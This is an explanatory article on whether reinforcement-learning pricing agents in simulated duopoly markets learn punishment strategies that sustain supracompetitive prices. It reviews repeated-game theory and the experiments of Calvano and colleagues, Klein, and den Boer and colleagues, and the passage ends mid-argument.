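# Punishment strategies learned by reinforcement learning pricing agents

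## What counts as punishment in a pricing game?

Many firms, especially in online retail, use software to set their prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to price roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Older pricing programs follow fixed rules, but newer ones can use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, records the reward from each and comes to favour those that brought higher rewards. In pricing, the action is a price and the reward is profit.

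Economists and computer scientists have been putting such programs into simulated markets since at least 2008 to see what prices they reach. The best-known of these studies is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). They found prices well above the competitive level, and whenever they forced one program to cut its price, a short price war followed. They concluded that punishment was holding the prices up. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices and the price war but rejected that conclusion. Who is right depends in part on what punishment means, which economists had defined fairly exactly decades before anyone simulated a pricing agent.

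### The standard market

Two firms sell products that are similar but not identical. In each round both set a price at the same moment, and each customer then buys from one firm, from the other, or from neither. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, lay out the version that Calvano and colleagues used as their baseline. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$ and its rival charges $p_j$, firm $i$ sells

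$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{1 + e^{(a-p_i)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_j)/\mu}}$$

Economists call this logit demand. Each exponential term measures a product's attractiveness, which rises with its quality $a$ and falls with its price. A firm's sales are its product's attractiveness divided by the sum of both products' attractiveness and 1, where the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the two products seem to customers. If $\mu$ is close to zero, a tiny price gap moves almost all customers to the cheaper firm, but some stay with the more expensive one when $\mu$ is larger. The baseline has $a = 2$, $\mu = 1/4$ and a cost of 1 per unit, so a firm earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$ per round.

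The Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price in a single round, is about 1.473. It gives each firm a profit of 0.2229 and serves as the competitive benchmark below. It is above the cost of 1 because the products differ; if they were identical, competition would push the price down to cost. The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, is about 1.925 and gives each firm 0.3375, or 51 percent more. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

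The firms cannot sustain that extra profit in a single round. If one firm cuts its price from 1.925 to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the demand formula gives a profit of 0.412 for the firm that cut and 0.20 for the other. The other firm's best reply to 1.66 is roughly 1.55, the best reply to 1.55 is roughly 1.51, and further replies fall by smaller amounts until they converge at 1.473.

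Results from this market usually come on one of two scales. The profit gain places the firms' average profit $\bar\pi$ between the Nash profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

The collusion index measures where prices fall between the Nash and monopoly benchmarks, as the profit gain does for profits. Both are 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the monopoly benchmark, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in between. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, the collusion index is 0.50 and the profit gain is 0.71, because profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price.

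### What repetition changes

Firms that compete repeatedly can base tomorrow's prices on today's. The importance of this depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the weight a firm puts on profit one round ahead. At the baseline value of 0.95, a unit of profit next round counts as 0.95 now, and a unit two rounds ahead counts as about 0.90. If the weight reflects only an interest rate $R$ per round, then $\delta = 1/(1+R)$, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission.

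Call the profit from staying at the high price $\pi^C$, the profit in the round of a deviation (a departure by one firm from the settled prices, usually a cut) $\pi^D$, and the deviator's profit $t$ rounds later $\pi^P_t$. Deviating does not pay if

$$\pi^{D} - \pi^{C} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t}\left(\pi^{C} - \pi^{P}_{t}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the gain from cutting the price today, and the right-hand side is the later profit lost because of the cut, discounted to today. The economic theory of collusion is, in a sense, about what rivals can do to make that loss outweigh the gain.

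The simplest answer is the grim trigger, which goes back to work by the economist James Friedman in 1971. Each firm charges the high price for as long as everybody has done so, and after any deviation it charges the Nash price for ever. The condition then reduces to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{D} - \pi^{C}}{\pi^{D} - \pi^{N}}$$

For two firms selling identical goods, Ivaldi and colleagues calculate a threshold of one half, because a firm that slightly undercuts its rival captures the whole market, doubling its profit for one round, and earns nothing afterwards. With three firms the threshold rises to two thirds, because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to capture.

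In the baseline market the threshold is lower. The best cut from the monopoly price gains 0.074 once, and the return to the Nash price costs 0.115 in every later round, so the cut is unprofitable for any $\delta$ above about 0.39 (Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent). At the 0.95 used in the simulations, the discounted losses add up to 2.18, nearly thirty times the gain. Even one round at the Nash price, followed by a full return to the monopoly price, would be enough, because it costs the deviator 0.109 after discounting, more than the 0.074 gained. A price war of a few rounds can therefore in principle make a one-round cut unprofitable, provided prices fall to about the Nash level.

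Patient firms can sustain high prices, but they will not necessarily do so. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that when two players are patient enough, equilibrium play can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. These include the payoffs from monopoly pricing and many that are worse for the firms. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to predict which of these outcomes a given industry will reach. Simulating learning agents is appealing largely for this reason.

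### Threats worth carrying out

A firm might announce that it will answer any price cut by selling below cost forever. A rival that believed this would never cut its price, so the firm would never have to take the losses. But if the rival did cut, the firm would have a strong reason to back down, because years of losses would hurt it too. A rival that understands this has no reason to believe the announcement.

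Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each firm's strategy must be a best response to the other's after every possible history of prices, including histories that would never occur if both followed their strategies. An ordinary Nash equilibrium of the repeated game requires only that neither firm could gain by leaving the path that play follows. The grim trigger meets the stricter requirement because once both firms expect the Nash price forever, neither can do better than to charge it.

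Punishments harsher than the Nash price are harder to sustain because they also hurt the firm that imposes them. In the 1980s, Dilip Abreu addressed this with a two-phase scheme known as stick and carrot. After a deviation, every firm charges a very low price for one round (the stick) and then returns to the high price (the carrot). If a firm doesn't charge the low price, the firms repeat the stick. In a 1986 passage reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), Abreu shows that the best such punishment is more severe than returning to the Nash outcome, and so can support more collusion.

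MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, derives the conditions for firms that choose quantities, and they carry over to prices. Write $\pi(C)$ and $\pi(S)$ for a firm's profit when both charge the carrot price or both the stick price, and $D(C)$ and $D(S)$ for the most it could earn in that round by breaking ranks. The scheme is subgame perfect if

$$D(C) - \pi(C) \le \delta\,[\pi(C) - \pi(S)] \quad\text{and}\quad D(S) - \pi(S) \le \delta\,[\pi(C) - \pi(S)]$$

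The first inequality ensures that firms don't gain by leaving the high price, and the second that they don't gain by shirking the punishment. The right-hand side is the same in both because the penalty for any disobedience is one more round of the stick in place of the carrot. If the carrot in the baseline market is the monopoly price and the stick is 1.428, the lowest price the simulated agents can charge, the penalty is 0.127. A firm gains only 0.074 from undercutting the monopoly price and less than 0.001 from shirking the punishment, so both conditions hold easily. A firm needs to remember only last round's prices to know whether to charge the high price or the low one. With just two prices to choose from, this is the rule that game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift.

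In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) generalised the idea by showing that a simple rule can support any outcome that subgame-perfect play can support. The rule consists of one path to follow from the start and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from the current path, even a punishment path, that player's punishment starts from the beginning. A small deviation and a large one by the same firm can therefore trigger the same response.

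### Why high prices alone are not collusion

Most economists define collusion as the use of a reward-punishment scheme and treat high prices as its result. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defends this view with the example of a government price floor. If firms successfully lobby for a legal minimum above the competitive level, customers pay supracompetitive prices even though nobody has colluded. Harrington says firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", so that a firm's price today affects its rivals' prices tomorrow, with rivals rewarding it for keeping its price high and punishing it for cutting. Harrington also requires some mutual understanding that everyone is following such a strategy, which brings the definition close to, but still short of, what lawyers mean by an agreement.

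The distinction matters in practice for learning programs because they can charge high prices simply by failing to optimise. Calvano and colleagues point to early simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning agents chose how much to produce and held output below the competitive level. Output fell even further when the agents had no memory of past rounds and gave no weight to future ones. An agent without memory cannot respond to what a rival did earlier, so punishment could not have raised prices there. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) and several other papers call this *spurious* collusion. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop programs that fail so badly to maximise profit, but that competition authorities should worry about high prices that persist when programs optimise well.

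Bichler and colleagues define collusion less strictly. They count any supracompetitive outcome as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce it without having been programmed to. This definition has some merit, since customers pay the same either way, but it combines three claims that need separate evidence: that prices are high, that a rival cuts its price after a deviation, and that the rival's cut is the reason prices stay high. Here, *retaliation* means only the observed price cut, whatever its effect. It becomes *punishment* when it is part of a strategy and makes deviating unprofitable. A *threat* is a punishment that influences a rival before the rival acts, because the rival expects it or has heard of it. *Tacit collusion* means high prices that punishment sustains without any agreement or communication. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply much the same standard to the simulated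 agents. They look for a rule that enforces a particular path of prices and makes leaving that path unprofitable.

### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

The agents in these studies are given no information about demand, costs, game theory or what a rival will do. They use Q-learning to learn from experience which prices to set, so retaliation can influence them only through that experience.

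A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each *state* it can face and a column for each price it can charge. In the standard setup, a state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous round. Calvano and colleagues allow 15 prices, evenly spaced from 1.428 to 1.970, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The number in each cell, its Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit the agent will earn if it charges that price in that state and the best prices it knows from then on. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit of 0.3375 per round is worth $0.3375/(1-0.95) = 6.75$.

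After each round the agent revises one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the old state, $p$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit just earned and $s'$ the new state, which consists of the prices both firms just set. The maximum is the highest Q-value in the new state's row. The learning rate $\alpha$, which is 0.15 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, determines how much one new observation changes the old estimate.

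To see the rule at work, let both firms have charged 1.89 last round, and let the agent now cut to 1.66 while its rival stays put. The demand formula gives it a profit of 0.40, up from 0.34. Say the cell for this cut held 6.40 and the best entry in the new state's row is 6.20 (both values are invented for the example). The new entry is

$$0.85 \times 6.40 + 0.15 \times (0.40 + 0.95 \times 6.20) = 6.38$$

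The cut earned more than staying at 1.89 would have, but its estimated value still fell. If the best entry in the next row had been 6.50, the same cut would have raised the value to 6.43. Most of the number in brackets comes from the next state, and very little from the profit just earned, which is why retaliation could work as punishment. If a rival regularly answers a cut with low prices, the entries in the rows that follow a cut fall, and over many rounds this lowers the estimated value of cutting.

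The agent also has to try prices that look bad to find out whether its estimates are wrong. In round $t$ it picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry in the current row. With $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, the value in the main experiment, two thirds of its prices are still random after 100,000 rounds, about 14 percent after 500,000 and under 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues estimate that random choice alone updates each cell about 20 times during training. Once training ends, the table stops changing, and the agent's learned policy is to charge the highest-valued price in each state.

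### When the rival is learning too

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, for a single agent in a stable environment, the Q-learning table converges to the true values. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a nearly self-contained version of the proof. Convergence requires that the agent keep returning to every cell indefinitely, and that profits and next states depend on the current state and action in a way that doesn't change over time.

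A rival that is also learning breaks the second requirement. The same cut from the same state may meet a passive rival in round 10,000 and an aggressive one in round 300,000, and the agent averages over the two as if nothing had changed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, concludes that this invalidates the usual convergence proofs and that agents which ignore the problem may never settle. (Strictly, the pricing experiments fail the first requirement as well, because random exploration fades so fast that it reaches each cell only a limited number of times.)

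*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes how two such agents learn in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At any moment, the rival's current strategy presents the agent with an ordinary, stable problem that almost always has a single best response. The agent learns towards that response, but as its behaviour changes, so do the rival's problem and best response.

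This causes more trouble in some games than in others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports one set of experiments by Hu and Wellman in which independent Q-learning agents converged in 20 percent of trials, while a method that computes an equilibrium at every step converged in all of them. Pricing agents could converge more or less often than that. Even if they do converge, their prices may not be best responses to each other. Calvano and colleagues accept that convergence and best responses can be checked only after the fact, by training the agents until their policies stop changing and then calculating what each could have earned against the other.

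## What did the Q-learning experiments find?

Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents in the standard market and ran 1,000 repetitions, called sessions, of every setting. The two agents in a session start out identical and play only each other, so sessions within a setting differ only in their random starting prices and the random prices the agents try while exploring. At the start, each cell of an agent's table holds the discounted profit the agent would earn if its rival picked prices at random forever. This is a sensible first guess because the rival's early prices are almost entirely random.

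The researchers had little to guide their choice of the learning rate $\alpha$ or of $\beta$, which controls how fast exploration fades, so they tried 100 values of each, for a total of 10,000 combinations. The values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.025 to 0.25. During training, random choice updates each cell only about 4 times when exploration fades fastest and about 450 times when it fades slowest.

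Each session ran until neither agent's policy had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive rounds, or until it reached one billion rounds. Nearly all sessions met the first condition, after between 400,000 and several million rounds. The main experiment ($\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$) took more than 1.5 million rounds on average, or about 170 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a faster learning method in the same market and reduced this to about 50,000 rounds, but learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in only 36 percent of simulations.

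Calvano and colleagues note that policies settle only when exploration has nearly ended, and by then the agents are hardly trying anything new.

### Prices and profits

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across all settings, and about 85 percent in the main experiment. It tended to be highest when the agents explored a lot and updated their tables slowly. Prices almost always ended above the Nash price but rarely reached the monopoly price.

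The zero point of these percentages is slightly imprecise because the Nash price of 1.473 isn't one of the 15 prices the agents can choose. The profit gain is about 12 percent if both agents charge the next price up, 1.51, and about −2 percent if both charge the next price down. A profit gain of 10 or 15 percent in these experiments therefore means roughly competitive pricing.

Although the two agents began as copies of each other, they ended up charging the same steady price in little more than a quarter of sessions. Others settled on two different steady prices or went round a repeating cycle. The main experiment came out as follows:

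| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share in which both agents best-respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant price | 27.7% | 86.6% | 68.6% |
| Different constant prices | 36.6% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 23.8% | 84.6% | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 79.3% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 84.9% | 50.5% |

When both agents settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. By the demand formula, two firms both charging 1.78 have a profit gain of about 0.87 but a collusion index of only about 0.67.

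### Were the agents optimising?

The researchers fixed one agent's learned policy and calculated the actual value of each price to the other agent in each state. They then did the same with the roles reversed.

In about half of the sessions, both agents played best responses in the states that play reached, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Most of the other sessions came close. Over all sessions of the main experiment, agents lost an average of 0.2 percent of their discounted profit by not best-responding, and the average loss did not exceed 1.2 percent at any setting. Calvano and colleagues wrote that agents often failed to best-respond because the price grid was coarse. The ideal price fell between two available prices, and the agent had settled on the wrong one. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained agent,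 which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute.

Profit gains were slightly higher where agents optimised better. Sessions that reached equilibrium had an average profit gain of 85.4 percent, against 84.9 percent for all sessions, and across settings the correlation between profit gain and equilibrium play was 0.12. This is weak evidence against the idea that the agents charged high prices only because they had learned badly, since in that case one would expect better optimisation to go with lower prices.

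Subgame perfection, which requires best responses in every state, was very rare. The loss from not best-responding averaged 1.8 percent across all 225 states. A price cut mostly leads to states that never occur in settled play, so the agents' reactions to a cut, if read as punishments, are generally not fully credible threats by the strict standard of repeated-game theory. Calvano and colleagues reply that agents learning purely by trial and error could hardly be expected to meet that standard.

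### The forced price cut

When an agent's strategy is a best response on the path of play, cutting its price isn't profitable overall. The reason may be that its rival would retaliate. To test this, the researchers waited until a session had converged, then forced one agent to spend a single round charging the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other agent followed its learned policy throughout, and the deviating agent returned to its own policy in the next round.

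In a session that has settled at a price of 1.78, the most profitable one-round cut on the grid is to about 1.62. The prices below are averages from the appendix to Calvano and colleagues' paper, and the profits follow from the demand formula.

| Round | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the cut) | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
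| 2 | about 1.56 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| 3 onwards | climbing back | climbing back | recovering |
| After about 6 rounds | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

In round 1 the rival still charges 1.78, because it can't yet respond to the cut. The deviator takes some of the rival's customers and earns about 0.03 more than usual. In round 2 the rival drops its price by 13 percent, to about 1.54. The deviator is free to choose its price again, but it doesn't return to 1.78. It charges slightly more than its rival and earns about 0.07 less than it did before the cut, so its loss in round 2 alone is larger than its gain in round 1.

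Both prices then rise over the next few rounds. In most cases the episode ends after five to seven rounds, and the deviator has lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. The percentage is small because the total includes all future rounds, and the cut leaves nearly all of them unaffected. For an agent earning 0.32 a round, discounted profits add up to about 6.4, and 3 percent of that is roughly six times what the cut brought in.

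More than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable in sessions that had settled on a common price, as were 93.6 percent across all sessions of the main experiment, including those with unequal prices or cycles. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same drop and return in 1,024 newly trained pairs and found the cut unprofitable in 92 percent of them, so the retaliation itself is well established.

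Calvano and colleagues also tried every other price cut on the grid, and the size of the cut made little difference to the rival's response. When prices had settled at 1.78, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 whether the cut was to 1.43 or to 1.74. The rival's percentage drop was larger when the settled price was higher, but its new price was usually near 1.55 regardless. Forcing the deviator to charge the Nash price for five rounds instead of one produced a similar pattern.

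The grim trigger never appeared in any session. The researchers think exploration rules it out. Sooner or later an exploring agent would have cut its price by accident, and both agents would then have been stuck at low prices until further random choices freed them. The agents' behavior is closer to Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy. But the punishment is milder than it could be, since prices stay above the Nash level, and prices then recover gradually, whereas in Abreu's strategy they recover immediately.

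The return also doesn't depend on how play was disturbed. The researchers traced play from each of the 225 states and found that in 92 percent of sessions every state leads back to the long-run prices, typically within about five rounds, even when both agents have deviated at once. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, even a price increase by one agent led to lower prices, though the drop was smaller than after a large cut. One of later critics' main objections to the 2020 study is that it calls such an indiscriminate reaction punishment.

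### The case for punishment

The forced cut shows that the rival retaliates and that a one-round cut usually loses money as a result. It doesn't show that retaliation is what keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues rely on several further observations to support that claim.

When the researchers removed the agents' record of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, the average profit gain fell to 18.5 percent, a little above the 12 percent that rounding up to the next price on the grid can produce by itself. The agents reached the one-shot Nash equilibrium in 27 percent of sessions and lost less than 2 percent on average by not best-responding. This is what one would expect if punishment sustains high prices, and it contrasts with the results of Waltman and Kaymak, whose earlier memoryless agents kept prices high. The comparison between agents with and without memory is imperfect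 because those without it had a table of 15 cells instead of 3,375, and the researchers also gave them a higher learning rate and much less exploration, so that they converged after about 5,000 rounds.

More memory didn't help either. When agents remembered the last two rounds instead of one, the profit gain was 57.4 percent and the forced cut was unprofitable in only 44.1 percent of sessions. The rival's immediate price drop shrank from about 13 percent to 3 percent, and the episode lasted about 24 rounds. Agents with more memory can in theory do everything that agents with one round of memory can, but they have more than 750,000 Q-table cells to fill, and the researchers report that more exploration restores some of the lost profit. These runs don't fit easily with a simple version of the punishment account, because prices stayed well above the Nash level even though most of the tested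 cuts were profitable.

**Patience.** Future retaliation should matter less to an agent that puts less weight on future profits. As the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95, the profit gain fell smoothly, reaching 16 percent at 0.35. This roughly matches the calculation in the previous section, in which grim-trigger punishment can support the monopoly price only when the discount factor is above about 0.39.

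The match is only approximate, however. The decline began well before the discount factor got that low, and when the researchers reduced it further, the profit gain rose again slightly, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict. Their explanation is that the discount factor also affects how the agent learns. Once a Q-value has settled, it is many times larger than the profit from a single round, so the weight of a new profit relative to the old estimate is about $\alpha(1-\delta)$. Lowering $\delta$ therefore makes the agent update faster, which can disrupt learning when there is a lot of exploration. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, lowering $\delta$ changed both how much the agents valued future profits and how they learned, and some of the fall in prices could come from the change in learning.

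When prices have settled at 1.78 and one agent is forced to cut its price only to 1.74, both agents overshoot that cut and charge around 1.55 in the next round. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would produce this drop, whereas a stable system drifting back to its resting point wouldn't first move further away from it. They also note that the deviator lowers its price further when it regains control, even though its rival has just charged a high price. They take this as a sign that the deviator is anticipating the punishment.

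The argument counts against a smooth, spring-like return, but it leaves other explanations open. A Q-learning agent treats its 15 prices as unrelated options, so neighbouring rows of its table can hold very different prices, and a small disturbance can produce a large jump. Some of the drop would also occur without punishment, because under the demand formula the most profitable one-round reply to a rival charging 1.74 is about 1.59. The agents went only slightly lower.

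Across the settings for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the rival's percentage price drop after a cut, a measure of how harsh the punishment was, had a correlation of 76.2 percent with the profit gain. The researchers call this "one more sign" of genuine tacit collusion, which fits because harsher punishments can support higher prices. But in the main experiment the rival tended to drop its price to around 1.55 regardless of where prices had settled, and a fall to 1.55 is a larger percentage drop from 1.93 than from 1.66. Higher settled prices would then come with larger percentage drops even if harsher punishment had not caused the higher prices.

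The memory and patience results are probably the strongest evidence of punishment, because the researchers changed the conditions that punishment needs and prices fell. The overshooting and the correlation describe how trained agents behave, and punishment is only one possible explanation for them.

### When firms take turns

In the experiments described so far, both firms set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unrealistic for competing pricing programs and had the agents take turns, using Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1988 model. Each price lasts two rounds, and the rival sets its price in between. Calvano and colleagues had doubts about this set-up because software can change prices very quickly and because committing to a price may itself make coordination easier.

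Klein's market is simpler than the standard one. The two firms have no costs and sell identical products. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices split it. At a market price $p$, customers buy $1 - p$ units. In the baseline, firms choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, in steps of one sixth. If both charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per round.

An agent sees only the price its rival is currently charging, so its table has 49 cells. Since it keeps its price for two rounds, it learns from both. If it charges $p$ when the rival's price is $s$, and the rival then moves to $s'$, the new estimate that enters the update is

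$$\pi(p,s) + \delta\,\pi(p,s') + \delta^2 \max_{p'} Q(p',s')$$

The first two terms are the profits before and after the rival's reply, and the last is the value of the agent's next move. A hostile reply therefore lowers the estimate directly through the second term, whereas in the simultaneous game retaliation affects the estimate only through the value of the next state.

Klein ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. Exploration fell from 100 percent at the start to 0.1 percent at the halfway point and almost zero by the end.

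In a single round, competition would push the price to cost or one step above it, but firms that take turns setting prices can earn more than that even in fairly competitive play. Klein therefore used a stricter benchmark based on Edgeworth cycles, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until the price reaches its lowest point, then one of them raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. The most competitive Edgeworth cycle earns each firm about 0.061 per round, roughly half the monopoly profit. Because this benchmark is different, Klein's profits are not directly comparable with the profit gains above.

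In 667 of the 1,000 sessions, the agents reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, and in 241 of those they earned the full monopoly profit. Most of the remaining sessions showed price cycles. Patience mattered here too, since agents with a low discount factor consistently settled on the competitive one-shot outcome.

Klein then tested the 241 monopoly sessions by forcing one agent to cut its price. Prices spiraled downward but returned to the monopoly level within a few rounds, and the deviating agent ended up with a net loss. The test shows how the retaliation unfolds, but the loss itself is unsurprising because Klein had selected sessions that were already in equilibrium, where by definition no deviation is profitable.

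Retaliation in Klein's market differs from retaliation in the simultaneous game in two respects. First, prices in each session stay low for several rounds and then jump straight back to 0.5. The average curve looks gradual only because the jumps come at different times. Second, and more importantly, the rival responds to a price that is still in force. If one firm cuts from 0.5 to one third, a rival that stays at 0.5 sells nothing, while one that goes down to one sixth earns 0.139 immediately. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the rival can react only after the round with the cut is over, and last round's prices have no direct effect on this round's profit, so retaliation depends on memory. In Klein's, it can begin as ordinary undercutting. When Klein let the agents see their own previous price as well, profits rose moderately, but the agents took longer to learn and reached equilibrium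 less often.

With 24 price steps between 0 and 1 instead of six, almost no session reached an equilibrium, and play mostly settled into Edgeworth cycles, in which the price falls in small steps and then jumps back up. The same agent always raises the price, at a cost to itself. The other agent benefits, earning around the monopoly profit or more, and is playing a best response. The agent that raises the price earns less and could do better with a different policy. Average profits still stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark.

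## How does trial and error produce retaliation?

A trained agent in the 15-price experiments has a policy that covers 225 situations, far too many to read as a strategy. den Boer and colleagues therefore kept the market but allowed only two prices, the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. An agent's table then has just four rows, one for each pair of prices the firms could have charged last round, and two columns. The agent earns the following profit per round:

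| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges high | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Agent charges low | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

A firm earns more in the current round by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, but both firms earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They say an agent cooperates when it charges the high price and defects when it charges the low price.

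### Rules that make a cut unprofitable

A choice of high or low in each of four rows gives 16 possible policies, and so 256 possible pairs. The researchers worked out which pairs are equilibria in the strict sense, with each policy a best response to the other from every row of the table. They found at most three, and in each one both agents use the same policy:

| Last round's prices | Always low | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
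|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | low | high | high |
| One high, one low | low | low | low |
| Both low | low | low | high |

Suppose two agents follow win-stay, lose-shift at the high price and one of them cuts its price for a round. The agent that cuts earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, a gain of 0.0304. Because the two prices differed, both agents charge the low price in the next round and earn 0.2229 each, 0.1146 less than at the high price. In the round after that, they return to the high price because both charged the low one. The cut therefore loses money if $0.0304 < 0.1146\,\delta$, which is true when the discount factor $\delta$ is above about 0.27.

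The deviator also has a reason to join the low-price round. If it charged high while its rival charged low, it would earn only 0.1180, and because the prices would differ again, the rival would charge low for another round. This may be why the deviators in the 15-price experiments lowered their prices once they regained control.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) derives the win-stay, lose-shift threshold for any payoffs. If $T$ is the profit from undercutting, $R$ the profit when both charge high and $P$ the profit when both charge low, the condition is

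$$\delta > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

Under grim trigger the low prices last forever, so a smaller discount factor is enough. The threshold is about 0.21, compared with 0.39 in the full market, because here a firm can only cut to the Nash price, which gains much less than the most profitable cut available in the full market.

### Why punishment has to wait

Early in training the rival's prices are almost entirely random. The low price then earns 0.295 per round on average and the high price 0.228, and the agent's current price doesn't affect the rival's next one. Frick points out that a rival that prices at random can't punish a deviation, so the best response to it can't be a collusive strategy. Agents in the two-price market therefore tend to learn to charge low in every row. Den Boer and colleagues proved that, for any number of prices, the only equilibrium is one without rewards or punishments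 when exploration is frequent enough.

Punishment becomes possible as exploration fades, and with two prices one can calculate when. A rival that follows win-stay, lose-shift but picks its price at random 29.2 percent of the time departs from that policy in 14.6 percent of rounds, because half of the random picks match it. These departures raise the low price's average advantage in the current round from 0.0304 to 0.0413, because an agent that charges the high price earns only 0.1180 when the rival happens to charge the low one.

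Random prices also weaken the punishment. When the rival charges low by accident, an agent that charged high can end up in a low-price round, and an agent that charged low can escape one. At a discount factor of 0.95, the expected later loss from charging low falls from 0.109 to 0.0413 at a random-choice rate of about 0.292, where it equals the gain. Above that rate, win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium. Grim trigger imposes a larger loss on a deviator, so it remains an equilibrium up to a rate of about 0.515.

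In the simulations, the random-choice rate $\varepsilon_t$ decayed with $\beta = 10^{-4}$, reaching 0.515 in round 6,633 and 0.292 in round 12,308. The researchers then trained 1,000 pairs of agents to see whether behavior changed around these rounds. The share of pairs that always charged low rose until about round 6,633, when grim trigger slowly began to appear. Hardly any pairs used win-stay, lose-shift before round 12,308, but many moved to it between then and about round 40,000. The calculation predicted the timing well, even though it treats each exploration rate as permanent.

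### How a pair moves to high prices

In the table of policies above, the entry for unequal prices is "low" in every column. A pair of agents that has learned to charge low in every situation therefore already responds to a price cut with a low price. To reach win-stay, lose-shift, the agents have to learn to charge high after both charged high and after both charged low. At least on this route, retaliation is left over from the competitive phase of training, and it becomes a punishment only when the agents start charging high prices in the other rows.

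The row for "both high" is the hardest to learn, because agents that always charge low reach it only when both pick the high price at random in the same round. This has probability $\varepsilon_t^2/4$, about 2 percent in round 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent in round 40,000. If both then charge high again, the estimated value of the high price rises, and if both charge low, the estimated value of the low price falls. Either change favors the high price. If one charges high and the other low, both agents' estimates shift in favor of the low price, because the agent that charged high earns 0.1180 and the one that undercut it earns 0.3679.

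Both agents also have to learn to stay at the high price at about the same time. If only one does, its rival keeps undercutting it, and the value recorded for the high price in its table falls until it switches back. As the agents explore less, they get fewer chances to try again.

About 41 percent of pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent on grim trigger and 3.6 percent on always charging the low price. The remaining 53 percent or so settled on policies that weren't an equilibrium. This test is stricter than the one that about half of the 15-price sessions passed, which covered only the states that settled play reached. Yet both agents charged the high price in about 75 percent of rounds. Pairs in the two punishing equilibria can account for at most 43 percentage points of that, so a large part of the high pricing came from pairs outside any equilibrium.

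That is a serious problem for the claim that these agents systematically learn to collude. Retaliation may still have mattered in the other pairs, since a policy can punish some deviations without being a best response everywhere. But den Boer and colleagues also argue that such pairs can pass the forced-deviation test.

The obvious fix for slow learning is to let exploration fade faster, but this mostly prevents punishment from being learned:

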